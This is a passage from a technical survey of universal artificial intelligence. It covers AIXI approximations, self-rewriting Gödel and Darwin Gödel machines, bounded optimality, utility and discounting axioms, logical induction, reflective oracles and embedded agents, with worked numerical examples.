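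The speed prior also assumes that the world takes little computation to simulate. That may be reasonable for much of everyday life, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Putnam's argument applies to the speed prior, as it does to every computable predictor, so there is some computable sequence that it fails to predict.

### An AIXI that could play Pac-Man

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues gave up universality to get an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, a method from data compression. It writes its history as bits and considers only hypotheses in which the probabilities for the next bit depend on at most the last D bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that at every node either stops or branches on the bit one step further back. There are 2 such trees for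 D = 1, 5 for D = 2 and about 210 billion for D = 6.

The method averages over all these trees without listing them. For each context, such as "the last bit was 0", it stores a probability P for the bits that have followed that context:

P(context) = ½ × C(context) + ½ × P(context with an extra 0) × P(context with an extra 1)

C treats all these bits as tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. The other term splits them according to the bit one place further back. At the maximum depth D the tree splits no further, so P equals C. A new bit affects only the nodes whose contexts match the most recent bits, so for D = 6 the agent updates seven nodes instead of 210 billion hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) shows that the formula gives larger trees less weight, much as Solomonoff's prior does with longer programs.

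For example, let D = 1, and suppose the eight bits after the first keep alternating. A single coin gives them a probability of about 0.0011. Using one coin after a 0 and another after a 1 gives them about 0.075. The two trees start with equal weight, so the odds are now 70 to 1 in favour of the tree that looks back one bit.

The agent also replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with random sampling. It plays out a limited number of futures drawn from its model, returns more often to actions that have gone well, and compares the actions' average rewards. Without being given the rules, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

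This was an impressive demonstration around 2010, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Context trees can't represent many simple patterns, such as the digits of π, which they predict no better than chance at any practical depth. Later game-playing systems used neural networks and achieved much more.

### Rewriting only with a proof

AIXItl can't improve its own method, so its running time keeps the factor 2^l even if a faster method would do the same job. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It begins with an ordinary learning method for choosing actions and a searcher that generates proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the resources computation uses, the rewards and whatever the designer knows about the environment. When the searcher proves that a particular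 rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine makes it.

The proof must show that switching now is better than waiting, because leaving the program as it is includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite that meets this condition is globally optimal, given the axioms, the available resources and the initial search method.

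Such proofs are hard to find. It may be feasible to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in half the time. But a proof that a new way of exploring will earn more reward has to cover every environment the axioms allow and everything the new program would do there, including any later rewrites of itself. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power, the machine may have to pass up real improvements.

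Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This isn't very convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes they have tested but can't prove are better.

### Replacing the proof with a test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that works the way those engineers do. They think most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

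The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools for running commands and editing files. The agent examines records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system picks the next agent to modify from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because one of them may lead to a better design many steps later.

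After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features included better editing tools and ways for the agent to review its own work. Two simpler versions did worse, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one in which the system always built on the latest agent and kept no archive. These comparisons are more informative than the scores, which newer models easily exceed.

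Tests give no guarantee, however. An agent that can solve half of all tasks has about a 1 in 18 chance of solving at least eight out of ten, so a search through many agents will find some that were just lucky. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by testing promising agents on more tasks. They also assume that agents that get better at programming tasks also get better at modifying themselves, which is plausible because self-modification is a programming task. But neither the language model nor the rules for choosing agents from the archive ever changed.

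Later systems relax some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This brings it closer to Schmidhuber's design, but it still lacks the proofs.

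### The best program for a given machine

AIXItl starts from ideal behaviour and tries to approach it with limited resources. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, suggested starting from the machine instead. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a program is bounded-optimal if it achieves the highest expected value of all the programs that M can run:

best program = arg max(l) V(l, M, E)

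where l ranges over those programs. The time a program spends thinking counts, because the environment doesn't wait.

A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long loses every game on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is, but its level of play is attainable by definition, unlike perfect play.

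Russell and Subramanian work out simpler cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures: A takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best result it has. Running A and then B is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence is worth more. C alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, C alone is worth 0.455 and A followed by B only 0.375, so the best program can depend on the machine's speed.

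Exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve for more complex agents, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. They construct such a program for unknown deadlines by running, one after another, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time. If each program is the best for its own deadline, a machine four times faster makes up for the time spent on the shorter attempts. Levin search uses the same doubling, but it also takes longer by a factor of 2^ℓ because it has to search for its programs without knowing in advance which will work.

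Bounded optimality changes what researchers look for, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the best program. It also leaves the problem of the prior, since someone still has to choose the environments and their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but don't claim to have proved, that simple designs which would be ideal on an infinitely fast computer are poor starting points for designing programs for real computers. The enormous amount of computation AIXItl requires supports that suspicion.

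The best program for a limited machine may also have to keep learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the environment runs the agent's program. The agent then always has less capacity than its environment, and it does worse if it stops adapting.

### When is efficient learning possible?

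Without time limits, predicting well and compressing well are nearly the same task. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey from October 2026, examines how much of this connection remains when both must be efficient. It draws on meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine how complex something is. A typical problem is to decide, for a string x and two numbers s and t, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. Running every such program for t steps always gives the answer, whereas no method can compute K for every string. It is not known whether the time-limited problem can be solved much faster.

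*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* presents some results that turn an efficient learner into an efficient compressor, and others that use compression to build a learner. In certain settings, efficient learning is possible exactly when a corresponding meta-complexity problem is easy. This is surprising because a learner has to produce a predictor, whereas the meta-complexity problem usually needs only a yes-or-no answer. In many cases, a procedure that can tell structured data from random data is enough to construct a learner.

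Some properties of the theory without time limits don't carry over. In ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing x, and then y given x, takes about as many bits as describing y, and then x given y. This property, called symmetry of information, doesn't hold in general for time-limited versions.

Cryptography suggests that efficient learning has firm limits. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce bits that no efficient observer can tell from coin flips. If the key has 128 bits, Solomonoff's method loses at most 128 bits, plus the length of a program for the function, before it predicts the output almost perfectly. An efficient learner that predicted the output much better than chance would break the function's security. So if secure pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, no efficient method can learn every pattern that short, fast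 programs produce. Narrower classes of patterns may still be efficiently learnable, and the important practical question is which of them resemble the data that real systems encounter.

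## What does the theory take from economics, and what does it offer in return?

AIXI maximises the expected value of a sum of rewards. Economists had already asked why a rational person should maximise an expected value, where the probabilities come from, and how much weight to give later benefits, and universal artificial intelligence builds on their answers. In return, it offers a prior for agents that know nothing about their environment, and its researchers have extended some of the economists' results.

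### From preferences to numbers

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Two of their four axioms are completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires an agent to rank any two lotteries, possibly as equal. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

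*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the other two axioms using someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. Independence requires this person to prefer a coin toss between apple and chocolate to the same toss between banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires some probability p at which they don't mind whether they get the banana for certain or a lottery that gives the apple with probability p and the chocolate otherwise.

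Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The break-even points determine the utilities. If the apple has utility 1, the chocolate 0, and the break-even point is 0.6, then the banana has utility 0.6. This person must therefore prefer the banana to an even chance of apple or chocolate, which has expected utility 0.5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so adding a constant to every utility changes no preference.

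The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a newcomer may not know the probability that the tram will be late. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption, using axioms about preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any circumstances in which they have the same result. If the preferences satisfy all the axioms, they determine both a utility function and a probability for every event. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if the tram is late than $100 if a fair coin lands heads must think a late tram more than 50 per cent likely.

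Savage's axioms make beliefs consistent but not necessarily sensible. An AIXI agent whose dogmatic prior makes it sure that any disobedience leads to permanent misery still maximises expected utility. Solomonoff's prior fills this gap with particular starting beliefs, although these still depend on the reference machine.

### When is a goal a sum of rewards?

The outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be whole histories, and each history then has a utility. AIXI's definition adds the assumption that this utility is a sum of rewards. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can take this form.

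Bowling and colleagues worked out when preferences can be expressed as rewards. If a reward may depend on the entire history, the four axioms are enough, because the reward for each step can be the change that step makes to the history's utility. But an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Practical systems usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

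A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. If the same step t comes before two possible futures, it must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, whatever the futures are. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of step t followed by history h has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 at some step marks the end of an episode.

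Suppose the commuter wants to take the bus once and the tram once over two days, in either order. After a bus day she must prefer the tram, which requires u(tram) to be greater than u(bus), but after a tram day she must prefer the bus, which requires the opposite. So no Markov reward can express this goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist and gives efficient algorithms for recognising them. Including yesterday's choice in today's observation easily fixes the problem here. AIXI doesn't need this fix, because its environments can already compute rewards from the whole history.

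Goals with limits on averages are harder to accommodate, because they can violate independence. For example, a taxi firm might want the highest average earnings with an average risk score of at most 1. Fast driving earns 10 with a risk of 2, and slow driving earns 4 with a risk of 1, so the firm chooses slow driving. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi leaves the garage, and staying there brings no earnings and no risk, fast driving earns 5 on average with an average risk of 1, while slow driving earns only 2. The firm then switches to fast driving. No sum of rewards can produce both choices. Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, so they neither confirm nor reject it outright.

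### Plans that an agent will not keep

Some ways of discounting future rewards lead an agent to abandon its plans. Suppose an agent divides each reward by 1 plus the delay. A reward of 10 now is worth 10, and a reward of 15 one step later is worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. But if both rewards are five steps further away, they are worth 1.67 and 2.14, and the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the 10 becomes available, the agent will take it instead, although it has learned nothing new. Many people likewise prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

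In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme. To keep its plans, an agent must hold the relative weight of two rewards constant as they come closer. In the example, the later reward has 6/7 of the earlier one's weight when both are far off, but only half when the earlier one is due. With geometric discounting the ratio is always γ.

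*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent can start with any weights for particular dates, and it is consistent exactly when its weights at every later age are proportional to the ones it started with. An agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores later ones is therefore consistent. So is one that gives step i a weight of 1/i², and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends such schemes for combining consistency with a growing horizon. Kim and Lee extend their guarantees for AIQI to other consistent schemes, but only if the weights fall faster than geometrically, which excludes 1/i².

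An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not consistent, and it can do very badly as a result. Lattimore and Hutter describe a prize that an agent can collect once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next always plans to collect the prize at the next step, so it never collects it and earns nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.95 takes the prize at the fourth step, when it is worth 4/5. Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes the problem because few games have such rewards.

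Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, cause only small losses. An agent that knows it is seriously inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game. It might, for instance, take a moderate reward now because it expects its next self to spoil a better plan. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable set of choices always exists under mild conditions, but there may be several such sets with different values. They consider this another reason to use consistent discounting.

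### Death or ignorance?

In December 2025, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extended AIXI from rewards to general utilities in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent can maximise any continuous utility function of the whole history. Continuity means that events in the very distant future make almost no difference to the utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent that doesn't discount can collect a single prize, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always makes the prize larger, but an agent that waits forever never collects it.

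General utilities also require deciding how to treat AIXI's missing probability, which comes from programs that stop producing percepts. On one reading, it is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that has two actions. The first is safe and gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

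On the other reading, the missing probability represents ignorance. The programs have stopped predicting, but the world may continue in any way. Wyeth and Hutter handle this with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward, and both readings give the same value. But in the example every reward is at least 1. Counting at least 1 per step for the missing probability adds 2/3 to the value of the dangerous policy, raising it to 4/3, and the agent now prefers that policy.

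Under the death reading, the agent's choices can also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference to an agent that lives for ever, but it can change the choices of an agent whose actions affect how long it lives. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the example makes the safe policy worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent prefers to risk death.

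Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The Choquet version has a computational advantage because a program can approximate its values from below whenever it can do the same for the utility function and the agent's beliefs. Under the death reading, this generally fails when rewards are negative. Still, this advantage is a weak reason to choose one attitude to risk over another.

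### Paying for thought

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An economist might reply that they are still optimising once the effort of thinking is taken into account. But finding the best balance between the quality of a choice and the effort of making it is harder than the original problem, and also takes effort.

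Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a way round this regress. In their model an agent starts with habitual choice probabilities p₀ and changes them to p, which maximises

expected utility − (1/β) × KL divergence of p from p₀

with the divergence in natural units. The divergence measures how much information the agent must process to depart from its habits, and 1/β is the price per unit. They derive this cost from the assumption that narrowing down the options in two stages costs as much as doing it in one. The solution is

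p(x) proportional to p₀(x) × e^(βU(x))

where U(x) is the utility of option x. At β = 0 the agent follows its habits, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to choose either of two options, with utilities 1 and 0. It then picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. At β = 1 its expected utility is 0.73, and deducting 0.11 for information leaves 0.62. If it always chose the better option, the deduction would be 0.69, leaving 0.31, which is less than the 0.50 from choosing at random.

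The agent can choose without solving this equation, by examining options at random until its resources run out and keeping the best one. An observer can then describe its choices with the formula, where β corresponds to the number of options examined. More searching brings smaller and smaller gains. If the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of m options is worth m/(m + 1) on average. If examining each option uses resources worth 0.01, the agent does best to examine nine, because the tenth would add only about 0.009.

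The formula has a known problem with near-identical options. Suppose the bus and the tram are equally good and the starting choice is uniform, so the commuter takes each half the time. If half the buses are then painted red and she counts them as a separate option, the formula predicts that she will take the tram only a third of the time. Ortega and Braun respond that new options may also change p₀, but they give no general rule for how.

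Penalizing the use of information is also different from limiting computation. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) calls agents that make this trade-off perfectly "bounded-optimal", but Russell and Subramanian used that term for the best program on a given machine, and β doesn't describe any machine. Finding the secret factors of an RSA key may require only a few hundred bits of information but an infeasible amount of computing time. Ortega and Braun left the penalty's connection to running time and memory for future work.

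### A market in mathematical statements

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet.

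Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 per cent. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof appears, make a profit of 50 cents on each. This trader exploits the market, meaning that its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. "Efficient" means that the time a trader needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

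*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively why such a market must learn. If an efficient method can detect some pattern in logic and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money. The trader doesn't need to know which statements are true. For example, if a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 45, buying both guarantees a profit of 15 cents.

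To build the market, Garrabrant and colleagues give each trader a limited budget and combine more and more traders into one firm. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the open questions turn out. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1, so none of its traders can exploit the market.

Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance the market. But a trader that moves continuously from buying to selling as the price rises must reach a price at which it does neither.

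The resulting algorithm is computable. Its prices become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to give high prices to any efficiently generated sequence of theorems, often long before their proofs appear. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In the limit, its beliefs dominate Solomonoff's mixture. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, because no program can compute the limiting prices.

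Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and no computable function bounds how long it takes to assign a high probability to a given theorem. It also isn't a theory of decisions, because no one can direct it to concentrate on one important question. It may be more valuable as a model. Economists often assume that people know every consequence of their beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can replace such reasoners in economics and game theory.

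### Are the axioms right?

People regularly violate the axioms. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a certain $1 million and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (the amounts are from a modern version). Many people take the certain million but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If $5 million has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10, and the second implies that it is less.

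Savage made the same pair of choices, then decided that one of them was a mistake. This supports Bowling and colleagues' reply that how people behave is separate from what their goals are. The reply is weaker for violations that people stand by after reflection.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets on an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black makes both choices rational. Someone who assumes the worst about the unknown proportions makes these choices. Red wins a third of the time, while black may never win. "Black or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time, while "red or yellow" may win only a third. Wyeth and Hutter's Choquet integral follows the same rule, and Ortega and Braun get a similar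 effect by giving β a negative value when the agent predicts its environment. They find Allais's choices harder to explain.

Completeness seems the most doubtful axiom. Suppose someone can't decide between careers in law and music, and an extra $100 a year for the lawyer doesn't settle it. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the $100 should have decided the matter, so perhaps the person has no ranking of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes such goals, as well as goals with no common measure. Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, but AIXI can't simply adopt it, because AIXI's equation compares all actions by a single number.

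## Can the theory describe an agent that is part of its world and meets others like itself?

AIXI's equation treats the agent and its environment as two separate things that exchange actions and percepts. A real agent is part of its world, where other agents may predict what it will do and some may work the same way. AIXI can't exactly represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its hypotheses include only environments that a program can compute or at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour can't be computed or approximated in this way. If two AIXI agents meet, the theorem that guarantees accurate predictions therefore applies to neither of them, though they might still predict each other well.

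### The economists' version of the problem

Much simpler players have the same difficulty. Suppose two people repeatedly show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, estimates it from past rounds, and plays the best response. But each player's choice actually depends on the past rounds, so neither player's hypotheses include the other's real strategy.

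Adding the missing strategy to the matcher's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the matcher then makes different predictions and so has a different best response, which the mismatcher's hypotheses may lack. The players need a set of hypotheses that contains the best responses of players who use it.

This is the grain-of-truth condition that AIQI also needs. In a game, it requires each player to give positive weight to what the others actually do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who meet this condition learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, see every move, and choose the best response to their beliefs.

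The proof has two steps. The first shows that the players' forecasts converge to the true probabilities, by the same theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that implies that Solomonoff forecasts merge. Each player is then responding optimally to beliefs consistent with the observed play, though these beliefs may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. The second step shows that, in this kind of game, some approximate Nash equilibrium produces almost the same play despite such errors.

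The condition is hard to meet. In 1997 the economist John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games, learning to predict opponents conflicts with playing optimally against them, because the strategies optimisers choose tend to fall outside the set they can learn to predict.

### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

One program can predict another by simulating it, but if A simulates B while B simulates A, neither ever finishes. An oracle that determines whether ordinary programs halt doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't cover programs that use the oracle. An agent with such an oracle could predict weaker agents, but not agents with the same oracle.

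In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano defined an oracle that can answer queries about programs that use it. Each query consists of a program T and a number p. The oracle answers yes if T, with access to this same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

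The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may randomise. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

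The same reasoning solves the coin game. Suppose the matcher shows heads if the oracle reports that the mismatcher's probability of heads is above 1/2, and tails otherwise. The mismatcher shows tails if the oracle reports that the matcher's probability of heads is above 1/2, and heads otherwise. If the mismatcher's probability were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails, contradicting the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore show heads exactly half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

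Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a reflective oracle exists. They showed that there is a fixed point, a set of answers that stays correct when programs use it. The prices in a logical inductor's market are a similar fixed point, at which the traders' orders balance. A program can estimate another program's probabilities by querying the oracle. Each query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth.

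The oracle also assigns output probabilities to programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns the output 1 a fixed probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then sum to 1, whereas in Solomonoff's semimeasures they can sum to less, but the choice of number within that range is arbitrary.

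In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles to define a new set of environments for an AIXI-style agent, containing every environment that a program with the oracle can compute. A program with the oracle can also compute the best policy for a mixture of these environments, so the set includes worlds that contain other such agents. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, such an agent has a grain of truth even among Bayesian agents of equal power. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also proved that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. An agent that uses this oracle still cannot be run, but it needs no stronger oracle from outside.

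Their proof of limit computability covered oracles that deal with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth and colleagues, extends it to more outputs and constructs strategies with a grain of truth for any computable game, including games in which players take turns. Some of these strategies converge to approximate Nash equilibria even if the players don't know the game at the start.

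The construction also provides the set of policies that Self-AIXI's convergence proof assumes. When Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle for AIQI, they must let the agent break ties at random, because the oracle randomises its answers to borderline queries.

### What goes wrong when an agent predicts its whole transcript

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter find that an agent called joint AIXI can fail to learn. Joint AIXI uses what seems to be an easier way to include the agent in its own hypotheses. It applies Solomonoff's method to predict its actions and percepts as one long sequence, then uses those predictions to work out which percepts would follow each action.

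AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as input, whereas joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict them too. None of those hypotheses can describe joint AIXI's own behaviour, so the mixture contains no grain of truth for the true transcript, and the usual guarantee no longer holds.

A toy example shows how predicting actions can interfere with predicting percepts. Suppose each step brings a reward with probability 0.7, whatever the agent does. Hypothesis A has the correct probability but treats the agent's actions as coin flips. Hypothesis B predicts every action correctly but gives the reward a probability of 0.5. At each step, B gains one bit over A on the action and loses about 0.12 bits on the reward. After 20 steps, B is ahead by about 17.6 bits on average, or roughly 200,000 to 1, so a mixture of A and B predicts rewards badly. AIXI would favour A because it doesn't score hypotheses on how well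 they predict actions.

In the full mixture, a third hypothesis that was correct about both parts would eventually outweigh the others. But if no program in the mixture can compute the agent's actions, there may be no such hypothesis.

Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that if a model trained on whole transcripts learns to predict actions and responses together, that doesn't by itself show it has learned how responses depend on actions.

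### Beliefs about universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., November 2025) keeps the joint prediction but enlarges the set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a universe, a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, including the effects of any other agents. The agent updates its weights after each percept and each of its own actions. To choose an action, it estimates the rewards it should expect given that it takes that action.

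Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it learns nothing about the environment from observing its own actions. An embedded agent, however, can learn about other agents from its own choices. If it thinks another agent may be running the same program, its own move is evidence about the other agent's move.

If the universes may use a reflective oracle, the set includes universes that contain embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues also constructed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the agent's own mixture instead of individual programs. Like Solomonoff's method, it leaves out the probability of stalled programs. But all the agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future. With either the oracle or the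 inductor, the agent has a grain of truth, so its predictions of itself and of the others converge to the true probabilities.

### Similarity as shared information

Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between an agent and its environment by how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones:

similarity ≈ K(agent) + K(environment) − K(universe)

up to a constant. Suppose the environment consists mainly of a second agent, and each agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Two unrelated agents take about 2,000 bits to describe. If the second is a copy of the first, the universe needs only the 1,000 bits and a short instruction to use them twice, say 10 bits. The similarity is then about 990 bits.

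By the same argument as in Solomonoff's error bound, an agent that treats the two programs as unrelated may lose up to about 2,000 bits before it predicts this universe well, while the embedded agent may lose up to about 1,010. These are upper limits, so the actual losses in a particular universe may be closer together. Averaged over the embedded agent's own prior, its loss is never larger than the other agent's.

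Meulemans and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's prior links agents and environments in this way for any reference machine, and that the similarity can be as large as we like. They argue that Occam's razor therefore supports a strong initial belief in copies. This argument is weaker than it looks because, although a universe with two copies is far more probable than one with any particular pair of unrelated agents, there are vastly more unrelated agents. Given the first agent's program, a copy's share of the prior is about 2^(−10), or one in a thousand, if the instruction to reuse the program takes 10 bits. This is much more than the 2^(−1000) it would get if its program were specified separately in 1000 bits, but it is still small, and the agent needs evidence to raise it.

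### The prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Now suppose each expects the other to make the same choice as it does with probability q, whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating looks better when q is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71.

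| Probability q of a match | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The players don't have to be certain that they are copies. Suppose a player believes with probability s that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats its choice as a coin toss. Then q = s + (1 − s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 when s is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

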